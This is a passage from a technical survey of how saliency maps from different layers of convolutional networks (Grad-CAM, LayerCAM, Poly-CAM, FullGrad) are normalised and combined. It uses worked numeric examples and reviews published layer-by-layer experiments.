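Suppose one channel has a gradient times activation of +5 at some position and another has −4. Adding them gives 1. LayerCAM discards the negative gradient before adding and gives 5. Taking absolute values before adding gives 9, but taking the absolute value of the sum gives 1 again. The plain sum, which Rebuffi and colleagues describe as a vote among the channels, is the only one of these methods that preserves the layer total.

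How signs are treated changes the comparison between layers if positive and negative scores cancel more in one layer than in another. In this invented example, the scores in each layer sum to 10, but the positive and negative scores total +100 and −90 in the early layer and +12 and −2 in the late one. The early grid is 224 by 224, the late one is 7 by 7, and no position has both positive and negative scores.

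| Treatment | Early sum | Late sum | Late average divided by early average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Drop negative scores | 100 | 12 | 123 |
| Take absolute values | 190 | 14 | 75 |

The sum of absolute scores is nearly 14 times as large for the early layer as for the late one, but the early layer's average is still lower because its grid is larger. Ranking the layers by this sum would make the early layer seem dominant, even though the late layer looks stronger in the heatmaps.

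There is some evidence that real networks have more cancellation in early layers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to compute how hidden layers of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and this correlation weakened with depth. They suggest that neighbouring edges and textures carry much of the same information, and that a channel needs effects of both signs to remove this redundancy. The result gives the direction of the effect but not the ratio of absolute to signed sums, because positive and negative contributions can be strongly correlated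 without being equal.

### Gradients that resemble noise

In deep networks without skip connections, gradients far from the output can vary almost randomly from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained networks with random weights. The simplest took a single number as input and had 200 ReLU units in each layer. They computed the gradient of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients resembled white noise.

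The gradient at a unit is a sum over the paths from that unit to the output where every ReLU is active. Two different inputs activate different ReLUs, so their gradients share only some of these paths, and the shared fraction shrinks with each layer further from the output. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, in fully connected networks with a standard random initialisation, the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ at a unit L layers below the output, or about 0.001 at ten layers.

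The variance of the gradient is the same at every depth in these networks. Individual gradients are noisy but not small, and only methods that average them get small values. If Z gradients are independent and scatter around zero, their average is typically 1/√Z times the size of a single one. This factor is 1/224 for a 224 by 224 grid and 1/7 for a 7 by 7 grid, so averaging would make Grad-CAM's early channel weights 32 times smaller than its late ones, before counting any effect of area on the gradients themselves.

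Gradient times activation does no such averaging, so its individual scores stay noisy but do not shrink. LayerCAM also keeps a separate gradient at each position, but it drops the negative ones, so the noise cannot cancel when the channels are added. The noise would then appear as a positive haze over the whole map.

Applying this result to saliency maps means extending it in two ways. Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients for different inputs, whereas Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions within one picture. The same mechanism could plausibly apply there, because each position covers a different patch and feeds different ReLUs, but the patches of nearby positions overlap. The theory also describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem. Their experiment on small photographs, which is closer to practice, used convolutional networks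 of 2 to 50 layers. The average gradient over a batch shrank with depth relative to the spread of the gradients, and it shrank much faster without skip connections.

Lee and colleagues plotted Grad-CAM's channel weights at the last two stages of a trained ResNet. At the last stage, a few channels stood out. One stage earlier, the weights were noisy and flat, and even the channels with the highest weights failed to pick out the object, a fish. The weights were normalised before plotting, so the plots show how noisy they were but can't show whether the earlier maps were fainter. Part of the contrast also comes from the network's design. At the last stage of a ResNet, the gradient is the same at every position, so averaging it loses nothing.

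Grad-CAM's averaged weights work badly in early layers. On photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from most of the earlier layers of ResNet-50 located the object less often than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which succeeds 69.6% of the time. They attribute this to early channels responding to both dogs and cats, which makes the averaged gradient useless for distinguishing the two.

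Skip connections can reverse the depth pattern for gradient maps. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that in a residual network without batch normalisation, the variance of the gradient at initialisation doubles with each layer back from the output, so ten layers back the gradient is typically 32 times larger. With batch normalisation, the variance grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so the gradient is about seven times larger after 50 layers. A map of gradients alone would therefore be brighter in early layers, at least when the maps have the same grid size. Gradient times activation may not follow this pattern, because activations in these normalised networks grow from input to output.

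### What has been measured layer by layer

Published measurements of map brightness at each layer are scarce. The brain-age study, *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, followed Jiang and colleagues in scaling up its shallow maps to compensate for low activations, but it gives no figures. Low activations can't be the full reason, because halving a layer's activations while doubling its gradients leaves LayerCAM's scores unchanged. Grid size probably contributes too. The study's network takes three-dimensional brain scans, and each pooling step halves all three dimensions. Four pooling steps separate the first convolutional layer from the fifth, so the first has about 4,096 times as many positions.

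The clearest numbers on scale come from pruning experiments, which scored whole channels instead of heatmaps. Molchanov and colleagues retrained VGG16 to recognise 200 species of birds, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, and ranked the channels by how much the loss changed. They then compared this ranking with the one from gradient times activation. Within single layers, the rank correlation averaged 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Across all layers together it was 0.14, but it rose to 0.73 when they divided each layer's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. On a flower dataset, the same step raised the correlation across layers from 0.02 to 0.70. The raw scores were therefore informative within a layer, but differences in scale made them nearly useless for ranking channels across layers.

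The direction of the error is less clear. According to the appendix, the raw criterion "ranks first layers higher", but rank 1 is the most important channel, so "higher" could mean more or less important. The area effect should make first-layer channels seem less important, because the scores are averages over positions and VGG16's first layer has 256 times as many positions as its last. Not every measure of importance has this problem. An older criterion based on second derivatives reached a correlation of 0.65 across layers on the bird dataset without normalisation, and 0.60 with it.

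In an experiment that removed channels one at a time, the typical importance of a channel fell with depth, whereas heatmaps usually get stronger with depth. This is probably partly because later layers have more channels. VGG16 has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last, so removing one late channel removes a smaller share of the layer. Every layer still had some channels that mattered a lot and others that hardly mattered.

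Faintness can also vary within a single map. *CG-fusion CAM* (2023), a study of laser damage on large optical components, found that shallow LayerCAM maps marked small damage sites well but only the edges of large ones. The low scores in the interiors are consistent with each shallow unit covering only a small region of the image, since a unit in the middle of a large site has no edge to respond to. Adding the deep maps partly filled in the interiors but hid some of the fine detail. To bring out the large sites, the study added the brightness of the original photograph, in which those sites are bright. That may outline the damage better, but the added brightness comes from the photograph, not the network's computation. Multiplying the shallow map by a constant would not have made the interiors brighter relative to the edges, because both would brighten by the same factor.

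## Ways of normalising the maps, and what each one changes

Rescaling each layer's map before adding them together keeps a strong late map from hiding a faint early one. The common formulas equalise different things, such as the maps' peaks or their totals, so the choice of formula can change which part of a picture appears to have mattered more.

### One pair of maps, three rankings

Suppose a picture has four regions, A to D, and two layers give them these scores:

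| Map | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Late | 4 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The late map strongly favours B and gives D nothing, while the early map slightly favours D. Three simple formulas put such maps on a common scale. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so that every map runs from exactly 0 to exactly 1:

N(m) = (m − min m) / (max m − min m)

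Division by the maximum makes the peaks equal and leaves zero where it was:

N(m) = m / max m

Division by the sum gives every map the same total, so each score becomes a share of its layer:

N(m) = m / Σ m

The table below shows the results of adding the two maps after each of these steps. The last column is the early map's multiplier divided by the late map's.

| Step before adding | A | B | C | D | Ranking | Boost to the early map |
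|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 10.03 | 2.02 | 0.04 | B, A, C, D | 1 |
| Division by the sum | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.33 | B, A, D, C | 133 |
| Division by the maximum | 1.15 | 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 | B, A, D, C | 250 |
| Min-max scaling | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 | B, D, A, C | 500 |

Only the boost affects the ranking, because the subtraction in min-max scaling lowers every region's score by the same amount. D ranks above C once the boost exceeds 100, above A once it exceeds 400 and above B once it exceeds 1,000. In these formulas, the boost depends on the extremes or sums of the two maps, not on any measure of how much each layer matters.

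Region D ranks above region A with min-max scaling and below it with division by the sum. Normalising the maps before adding them therefore changes the ranking as well as the display. Rescaling the combined map changes only the display, because every region keeps its rank.

### What the simple formulas discard

Min-max scaling discards a map's overall strength, so it stretches even an almost empty map to the full range. Suppose the early map contains only noise, with scores of 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003. Min-max scaling turns these into 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. When the maps are added, D ties with B for first place because its noise score of 0.0003 has become 1.

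The same thing can happen when a user requests a map for the wrong class, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Every layer map may be faint, but each one still peaks at 1 after scaling, so the dog heatmap can look as definite as the cat heatmap. Dividing by the maximum or the sum has this drawback too, because both remove a map's overall strength.

Nearly flat maps are a particular problem for min-max scaling. For example, if a map's scores are 0.030, 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032, dividing by the maximum puts them all between 0.94 and 1, so adding the map barely affects the ranking. Min-max scaling converts the same scores to 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, stretching a difference of a few per cent across the full range from 0 to 1.

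Min-max scaling also moves the zero point of a signed map. It turns scores of −1, 0 and 3 into 0, 0.25 and 1, so a position that had no effect on the output looks mildly important. Dividing by the maximum keeps that position at 0.

Both formulas depend on a single extreme score. If one pixel in a non-negative map scores 20 times higher than any other, the rest end up between 0 and 0.05. Winsorising reduces this problem by replacing scores above a chosen percentile with the score at that percentile. Winsor-CAM, a 2025 method by Wall and colleagues, uses this technique to limit dominant layers.

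Dividing by the sum takes every score into account, so one bright pixel has less influence on the scaling. However, maps with equal totals can still have very different peaks, as the earlier comparison of thin whiskers with a broad blob showed. Nyiri and Gibaru's correction for residual blocks is related to this formula, since it restores the total of each path.

Dividing each map by its sum does not balance the layers when the maps hold signed gradient-times-activation scores from a ReLU network without biases. These scores add up to the class score at every layer, so dividing each map by its own total before enlargement divides them all by the same number. This is global normalisation, and the late map remains as dominant as it was.

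### Squashing with the normal distribution function

Mundhenk and colleagues use a curve instead of a straight-line rescaling. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the layer map, their formula is

N(m) = Φ((m − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. A score equal to the map's mean becomes 0.5, and scores one, two and three standard deviations above the mean become 0.84, 0.98 and 0.999.

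The formula puts every map's mean at the same level and measures scores in units of that map's standard deviation. It also removes most of the difference between high and very high scores, so a single extreme pixel can't push the others towards zero as it does in min-max scaling. An extreme pixel still has some effect because it increases the standard deviation.

In the example with four regions, A's score is the mean in both maps, so it gets 0.5 from each. The sums are 1.45 for B, 1.06 for D, 1.00 for A and 0.38 for C, the same ranking as with min-max scaling. D receives 0.14 from the late map even though its score there was 0.

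This effect is larger in sparse maps. In a 7 by 7 map where one cell scores 1 and the other 48 score 0, the mean is about 0.02 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the empty cells lie only slightly below the mean. They become 0.44 and the bright cell becomes 1, which leaves a contrast of 0.56. A map with scores spread evenly around its mean can span nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Equal depth weights after this step therefore favour maps with evenly spread scores over maps with one isolated peak.

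Mundhenk and colleagues compared three sets of depth weights for averaging the maps from the five grid sizes of ResNet-50, listed here from the earliest layer to the last:

| Basis for the weights | Weights | Share of the first layer | Share of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Rule of thumb | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 7% | 33% |
| Measured accuracy of each layer's map | 0.18, 0.15, 0.37, 0.40, 0.72 | 10% | 40% |

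The third set of weights came from an experiment that masked the activations of one layer at a time according to its map and retrained the later part of the network. Unlike the boosts in the four-region example, these weights are the same for every picture and have a stated reason.

### Sum, maximum and product

The rule for combining the maps matters as much as the normalisation. Dividing the example maps by their maxima gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 1 for the early layer and 0.4, 1, 0.2 and 0 for the late one. Three ways of combining them put D in three different places:

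| Rule | A | B | C | D | Place of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.15 | 1.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Third |
| Maximum | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Joint first |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Last |

With a sum, a high score in one layer can make up for a low score in another. An average gives the same ranking, because it only divides the sum by the number of layers.

The element-wise maximum keeps only the highest score at each position. Fine detail from an early map therefore keeps its full score even if no other layer highlights it, which is why Shi and colleagues preferred the maximum to an average. But the maximum preserves noise in the same way. If five maps contain independent noise spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average is typically around 0.5, while their maximum is typically around 0.83. The background grows brighter with each noisy layer, and min-max scaling makes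 this worse by amplifying the noise in nearly empty maps.

Taking the maximum also requires maps on similar scales. For the raw example maps, it gives 4, 10, 2 and 0.04, so the early map contributes only where the late map is zero.

Multiplying the maps keeps a region only if it is nonzero in every layer. Domeniconi and colleagues' 2026 method relies on this when it multiplies shallow maps by deep ones to remove background detail. But the multiplication also removes any object missing from the deep map, however clearly the shallow map marks it.

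Multiplying a layer map by a constant does not affect the ranking in a product, but subtracting a constant does. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score in every map to zero. In the example, this changes C's early score from 0.02 to 0, so C's product is also 0, although its original scores in both layers were positive. Signed maps cause a different problem because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

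Mundhenk and colleagues compute layer maps that measure how strong and how varied the activations are at each position, without reference to any class. They add class information by multiplying the combined map by a Grad-CAM++ map, which keeps the parts relevant to one class. Multiplying it by 1 minus the Grad-CAM++ map instead shows which active regions did not contribute to that class.

They also offer a display that doesn't reduce the layers to a single score. Brightness shows the maximum over the normalised maps, and hue shows the average depth of the activity, from violet for early layers to red for late ones. A region that is strong in only one layer has a vivid colour, while a region that is equally strong in all of them is white or grey. In the four-region example, D would be a vivid violet and B much paler, but the maximum alone would hide this difference. The colours still depend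 on the normalisation, so violet means that a region is strong relative to the rest of the early map.

### LayerCAM's scaling and the brain-imaging study

LayerCAM combines layers with the element-wise maximum after boosting the shallow maps. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, the 2025 study that predicts age from brain scans, gives the scaling formula as

N(m) = tanh(γ · m / max m), with γ = 2

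The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off towards 1. With γ = 2, the peak of every scaled map becomes 0.96, a score at half the peak becomes 0.76 and a score at a tenth of the peak becomes 0.20. The formula equalises the peaks, like division by the maximum, but also raises low and middling scores. A peak that was twice as bright as its surroundings ends up only 1.27 times as bright.

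The study took the value 2 from Jiang and colleagues, who had found that it worked best for locating objects in photographs. The best value may be different for brain scans.

Users of LayerCAM have scaled different layers. The brain-imaging study scaled the first four of its five layer maps. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) also used five layers when they compared LayerCAM with their own method in *Poly-CAM*, but scaled only the first two. The third and fourth maps therefore peaked at 0.96 in the brain-imaging study but kept their original values in the Poly-CAM comparison.

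The brain-imaging study replaced the maximum with a sum so that every layer would contribute and extreme values in the deeper maps would not dominate. In the four-region example, the scaled early map is 0.91, 0.91, 0.76 and 0.96, while the late map keeps its scores of 4, 10, 2 and 0, which are still larger in three of the four regions.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
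| Sum | 4.91 | 10.91 | 2.76 | 0.96 |

With the maximum, the early map has no influence on A, B or C, because the late map exceeds 0.96 at all three. The sum includes the early map everywhere, so the first reason holds. The second holds only in part, because the late map still accounts for most of the combined scores and the ranking is the same as with no scaling.

The formula does not scale the last map, so the balance between the layers depends on that map's raw size. If the late scores were a hundred times smaller, the sums would be 0.95, 1.01, 0.78 and 0.96, and D would move from last place to second. The balance also depends on the unit of the prediction. If a network gave the age in months instead of years, its output and gradients would be 12 times as large. The last map would become 12 times brighter while the scaled maps did not change, so the highlighted brain regions could differ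 even though the predicted age was the same.

Scaling the last map by the same formula would remove this dependence on units. The sums in the example would then be 1.57, 1.87, 1.14 and 0.96, which again puts D last. D ranked above C after division by the maximum, but tanh reverses their order because it raises C's middling scores in both maps.

Finally, the study divides each person's combined map by its maximum and then averages the maps over all participants. The division doesn't change the ranking of brain regions within any one person's map, but it does change the group average, because a person with uniformly faint scores counts as much as a person with strong ones.

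### Block-wise normalisation in Poly-CAM

Poly-CAM uses the early layers only to decide how to distribute the late map's scores over finer positions. It starts with the map of the last layer and works backwards. At each step it enlarges the current map to the grid of the next earlier layer and multiplies it by a normalised version of that layer's map:

Pₗ = N(mₗ) · enlarge(Pₗ₊₁)

N(m) = m / (average of m in the surrounding block)

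A block is the group of fine cells that corresponds to one cell of the coarser grid. In VGG16, each step doubles the resolution, so a block has 2 by 2 cells. Four steps take the map from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224.

Suppose a coarse cell has a score of 10, and the four early-layer cells beneath it have scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. Dividing these four scores by their average, 0.02, gives normalised scores of 0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 10 gives 5, 15, 10 and 10, which average 10, the same as the coarse score. If the early scores in this block were a hundred times larger, the result would be the same.

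Block-wise normalisation gives every block of the early map an average of 1. It keeps the pattern within each block but discards differences in brightness between blocks. In practice the averages are only approximately 1, because the method interpolates between block averages to avoid visible edges. A block containing only zeros needs a special rule, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

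Dividing the early map by a different number in each block changes the ranking of values in the product, whereas scaling the whole map by one constant does not. Englebert and colleagues wanted a region with a high score in the late map to keep that score at every finer resolution, even if the early layer responded only weakly there.

When they left this step out, the maps in their example pictures shrank to a few high-contrast features such as eyes, mouths and beaks, and sometimes marked objects outside the target, such as a diver next to a shark. Repeated multiplication is a likely cause. If an eye is three times as bright as its surroundings in each of five layer maps, it is 3⁵, or 243, times as bright in their product. With block-wise normalisation, an eye that fills a whole block in one layer's map gains little from that layer. The comparison was visual, but the pictures clearly show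 that normalisation can change what a product of maps highlights, as well as what a sum highlights.

Poly-CAM also avoids gradients. For each channel, it masks the picture according to the channel's activations and uses the resulting change in class probability as the channel's weight. This keeps the noise of early-layer gradients out of the maps but requires running the network again for every channel.

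### Rescaling every channel in FullGrad

The normalisations so far act on whole layer maps, but FullGrad rescales each channel separately. Srinivas and Fleuret define the combined map as

M = ψ(x · ∂f/∂x) + Σₗ Σ꜀ ψ(bias-gradients of channel c in layer l)

ψ(m) = enlarge(rescale(|m|))

The operation ψ first takes absolute values, so evidence against the class counts the same as evidence for it. It then applies min-max scaling and enlarges the map to the input size by bilinear interpolation.

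Every channel's map now peaks at 1, so a layer with 512 channels has eight times the weight in the sum of a layer with 64. In VGG16, the six layers with 512 channels hold 73% of all convolutional channels, and the first two layers hold 3%. Weighting every channel equally therefore gives the late layers much more weight than the early ones. Dividing each layer's sum by its number of channels would correct this.

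Someone reimplementing the method can easily overlook that each channel is rescaled separately. If the rescaling used one minimum and one maximum for a whole layer, only the strongest channel would reach 1 and the weak ones would stay weak. With separate rescaling, a channel whose bias-gradients are all close to zero has as large a peak as the most influential channel in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret chose separate rescaling because it produced the sharpest maps. They attribute this to each channel indicating the important positions independently of the others.

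They also found that the best form of ψ depends on the task. One test involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting the right pixels. This requires knowing which pixels count for the 8 and against the 3, and taking absolute values removes the sign that shows this. Enlarging the maps without any other processing worked much better. The same minimal version did worse when they removed pixels from photographs or retrained networks on the altered pictures. For removing pixels from handwritten digits, taking absolute values without rescaling worked best.

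Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise users to choose the processing according to the evaluation measure that matters for their application. This is practical, but if someone picks a normalisation because it scores well on deletion, a good deletion score is no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful.

### One scale for all layers

Global normalisation keeps the differences in strength between layers that the per-layer formulas remove. *CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that computes a map for every layer and shows the maps one after another as a video, with either global or per-layer normalisation. Since the tool never adds the maps together, the choice affects only what a viewer can compare.

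Local normalisation is min-max scaling with each layer's own minimum and maximum. It shows which pixels matter most within a given layer. Global normalisation uses the lowest and highest scores found in any layer. It shows how important the pixels are on the scale of the whole network, and therefore which layer has the strongest map.

One example is the first block of layers in DenseNet161, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of several earlier ones. The block's map shows small, pattern-like details with local normalisation, but is much fainter with global normalisation because its scores are low compared with those of other layers.

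A faint map in the global view doesn't necessarily mean that its layer matters less. The grid in DenseNet161's first block has 64 times as many positions as the grid in its last, and a larger grid can by itself lower the average score of a gradient-based map.

Global normalisation would not have helped with the four-region example. The lowest score in either map is 0 and the highest is 10, so the early map becomes 0.003, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.004, and the sum still ranks the regions B, A, C, D. The early map's pattern also disappears when the map is saved as an ordinary image, because the file has only 256 levels of brightness and all four scores round to the same one.

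### What common software does

Several widely used programs let users select more than one layer, but they handle the selection differently. An early version of MONAI, a medical imaging library, accepts several target layers but uses only one, by default the last. TorchCAM has let users select several layers and fuse their maps since release 0.3.0, and its demo program does this automatically when a user enters more than one layer name.

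AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite and aerial images, averages the selected layers' maps by default. Its code shares this design with pytorch-grad-cam, a popular library for Grad-CAM and related methods, which sets the negative scores in each layer's map to zero, rescales the map to between 0 and 1 and enlarges it. The library then averages the maps and rescales the result. This is the combination of min-max scaling and equal weights that put D above A, and it gives an almost empty map the same weight as any other.

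*Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to pytorch-grad-cam, recommends LayerCAM especially for lower layers. The library's LayerCAM option computes each layer map by the published formula, but then averages the maps as it does for any other method, without applying the tanh scaling or taking the maximum. Testing its combined output for several layers therefore does not test the method that Jiang and colleagues published for combining layer maps.

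## What experiments on convolutional networks show about weighting layers

Normalising the early layer maps is worthwhile only if strengthening them improves the combined map. A fair test keeps the saliency method and the network fixed and compares the combined map with the best single-layer map. Few experiments do this. Most papers that combine layers also change several other things, and many measure only how well the map locates the object, which is weak evidence about what the network used.

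### Nine saliency methods, with and without combining

Rebuffi and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They applied nine saliency methods to ResNet-50 and VGG16 and scored the maps with the pointing game on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC. They also reported scores on a "difficult" subset, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and an object of another class is present.

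They tried four sets of depth weights:

- *Feature spread* weights a layer by how much its average activations differ from picture to picture.
- *Linear-probe accuracy* weights a layer by how accurately a simple linear classifier, trained on its activations, recognises the class.
- *Linear* weights grow in proportion to depth. The five VGG16 layers get weights of 1 to 5, so the first has 7% of the total and the last 33%.
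- *Uniform* weights are equal.

They combined the maps either as a weighted sum or as a product with the weights as exponents, which makes eight combinations for each method. The table gives the pointing-game accuracy, in per cent, of the best single layer and then of the best combination. Linear approximation is their name for gradient times activation.

| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG16, all | VGG16, difficult |
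|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |
| Gradient, largest channel | 83.9 → 83.3 | 70.3 → 69.4 | 86.6 → 82.7 | 66.4 → 67.4 |
| Gradient, sum of channels | 80.0 → 77.4 | 62.9 → 59.5 | 76.8 → 77.2 | 57.9 → 59.4 |
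| Contrastive excitation backprop | 90.7 → 88.6 | 82.2 → 82.2 | 82.1 → 78.2 | 67.0 → 65.2 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |
| Excitation backprop | 84.5 → 83.1 | 71.5 → 71.3 | 77.5 → 75.7 | 57.8 → 56.1 |
| Guided backprop | 82.3 → 81.0 | 67.9 → 63.4 | 75.8 → 74.4 | 53.0 → 51.6 |

Combining layers raised accuracy in 13 of the 36 cases, lowered it in 22 and left one unchanged. Only linear approximation and selective NormGrad improved in every column. Three methods had mixed results, and the other four never improved. Still, a combination of linear approximation maps had the highest accuracy in each column.

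The table shows only the best of eight combinations, chosen on the same pictures that produced the scores, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The best single layer was chosen the same way, but from fewer candidates. This selection makes the 22 losses more convincing, because in each one all eight combinations did worse than the best layer.

The gains are modest. For VGG16 on the difficult pictures, linear approximation's miss rate fell from 25.5% to 22.6%, which eliminates about one miss in nine. Both networks improved more on the difficult pictures than on the full set, which is consistent with early maps helping mainly with small objects. However, the eight gains are not independent confirmations, because the difficult pictures are part of the full set and both successful methods multiply gradients by activations.

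### Which depth weights helped

Rebuffi and colleagues also report results for each set of weights for the two methods that always gained. The table averages these results over both methods, both ways of combining maps and both sets of pictures, and gives them in percentage points relative to the best single layer.

| Depth weights | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy | +1.3 | +1.2 |
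| Linear in depth | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Uniform | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Feature spread | +1.4 | −4.9 |

Uniform weights improved the results in all eight comparisons on ResNet-50 but made them worse in seven of the eight on VGG16, so equal weighting was a poor choice for VGG16 even with the two methods best suited to combining. Linear weights and weights based on linear-probe accuracy improved the results in all sixteen comparisons. The linear weights, which only require counting layers, worked nearly as well as the probe-based weights, which require training a classifier at each layer.

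Feature spread did best on ResNet-50 and by far the worst on VGG16. It usually rises with depth, but in VGG16 it falls over the last two layers, even though the linear classifiers keep getting more accurate there. Rebuffi and colleagues point out that feature spread depends on the absolute size of the activations. Because that size is partly arbitrary in a ReLU network, rescaling a layer can change its depth weight without changing what the network computes.

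Rebuffi and colleagues describe normalising the weights but not the maps, so the experiment doesn't directly test per-layer normalisation. If the maps kept their original scales, equal weights in the sum did not give the layers equal influence. The products avoid this problem because multiplying a map by a constant doesn't move the product's peak. The products presumably use only positive scores, since negative ones have no real fractional powers. Counting only the products, weighting by linear-probe accuracy gained an average of 1.4 points on ResNet-50 and 1.5 on VGG16, while uniform weights gained 1.0 on ResNet-50 and lost 0.4 on VGG16. The advantage of favouring later layers therefore doesn't come only from differences in scale.

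Rebuffi and colleagues report only pointing game scores for the combined maps. The pointing game checks only whether a map's peak lands on the object. The combined maps' peaks did so more often, but this doesn't show that the maps were more faithful to the network or that their extra detail was correct.

### Class sensitivity and Grad-CAM's early maps

Rebuffi and colleagues argue that later layers should get more weight because features become more sensitive to the class with depth. As evidence, they cite the rise in linear-probe accuracy. If a linear classifier can't tell dogs from cats using a layer's activations, those activations probably represent fur, edges and other things the two animals share.

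That measures only the activations, but a saliency map can also use gradients, and the gradient at an early layer depends on how the later layers process that layer's output. An early channel may respond equally to a dog and a cat, while its gradient for the "cat" score is positive on the cat and negative on the dog.

Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 on both animals, with gradients of 0.5 at the cat and −0.3 at the dog. Gradient times activation gives 1.0 for the cat and −0.6 for the dog, which separates them. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.1, so both animals score 0.2. Normalising this layer's map cannot restore the difference, because the two scores are already equal.

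Grad-CAM's accuracy on VGG16 fell from 86.6% to 80.6% when Rebuffi and colleagues combined layers, because all their sets of weights give the earlier layers some influence and Grad-CAM's maps from those layers are poor. On the difficult pictures, always pointing at the centre succeeded 42.4% of the time, and Grad-CAM maps from most of ResNet-50's earlier layers did worse.

NormGrad uses only the lengths of the gradient and activation vectors, so evidence against the class raises the score as much as evidence for it. Selective NormGrad multiplies gradient and activation channel by channel, drops the negative products and takes the length of what remains. With extra layers, NormGrad did worse in every column and selective NormGrad did better. The two formulas differ in more than their treatment of signs, but the result suggests that extra layers help only when their maps are specific to the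 chosen class.

Rebuffi and colleagues also measured how sensitive the maps were to class. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed the correlation between VGG16's maps for its most likely and least likely classes. The least likely class is almost certainly absent from the picture, so they wanted a correlation near zero. Excitation backprop and guided backprop produced nearly the same map for both classes, with correlations close to 1 at every layer. Linear approximation and Grad-CAM had negative correlations, since a feature that supports one class often counts against the other. Contrastive excitation backprop came closest to zero but did not gain from combining layers in any column, so class sensitivity is not sufficient for combining to help.

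### Class information in early layers

Relevance-CAM, which weights channels by relevance instead of averaged gradients, shows how much of the weakness of maps from early layers comes from the saliency method. Lee and colleagues measured how well maps from the four stages of ResNet-50 overlapped with boxes drawn around the object, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They also tested Score-CAM, which masks the picture with each channel in turn and weights that channel by the network's confidence when given the masked picture.

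| Stage of ResNet-50 | Relevance-CAM | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Last | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

All three methods have the same overlap at the last stage, but at the first stage Relevance-CAM's overlap is two and a half times Grad-CAM's. The methods use the same activations, so the difference comes from how they weight the channels. A depth weight chosen for Grad-CAM would therefore be much too low for Relevance-CAM's early maps.

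Lee and colleagues conclude that even the first stage of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information. In their example, the Relevance-CAM map from that stage separates a zebra from the elephant beside it. Relevance-CAM gives each channel a single weight, so the weights cannot carry information from later layers about where the zebra is. Some early channels must therefore respond to the zebra and not the elephant.

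But a channel that detects stripes would be enough to separate a zebra from an elephant, and it would also respond to a striped shirt. In another of their examples, the maps of a magpie from the third and fourth stages mark only the bird, the second-stage map begins to mark the bar the bird is sitting on, and the first-stage map marks both clearly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early layers treat the bar as part of the class because ImageNet's magpies often sit on branches. Alternatively, the same early channels could be responding to the edges of both the bird and the bar.

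The faithfulness test was less favourable to early layers than the overlap scores were. When ResNet-50 was given only the half of the pixels that scored highest in a Relevance-CAM map, its confidence fell more with second-stage maps than with last-stage ones. Its confidence rose for 17% of pictures with the second-stage maps and for 26% with the last-stage ones. In VGG16 the gap was wider, at 4% for an intermediate layer and 25% for the last. No early stage in ResNet-50 beat the last one on either location or faithfulness. Early maps could still add something when combined with others, but Lee and colleagues did not test combinations of stages.

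### Removing the noise from shallow maps

The training experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold useful detail mixed with background. If so, a larger depth weight for these layers would amplify both, so a combination needs a way to remove the background.

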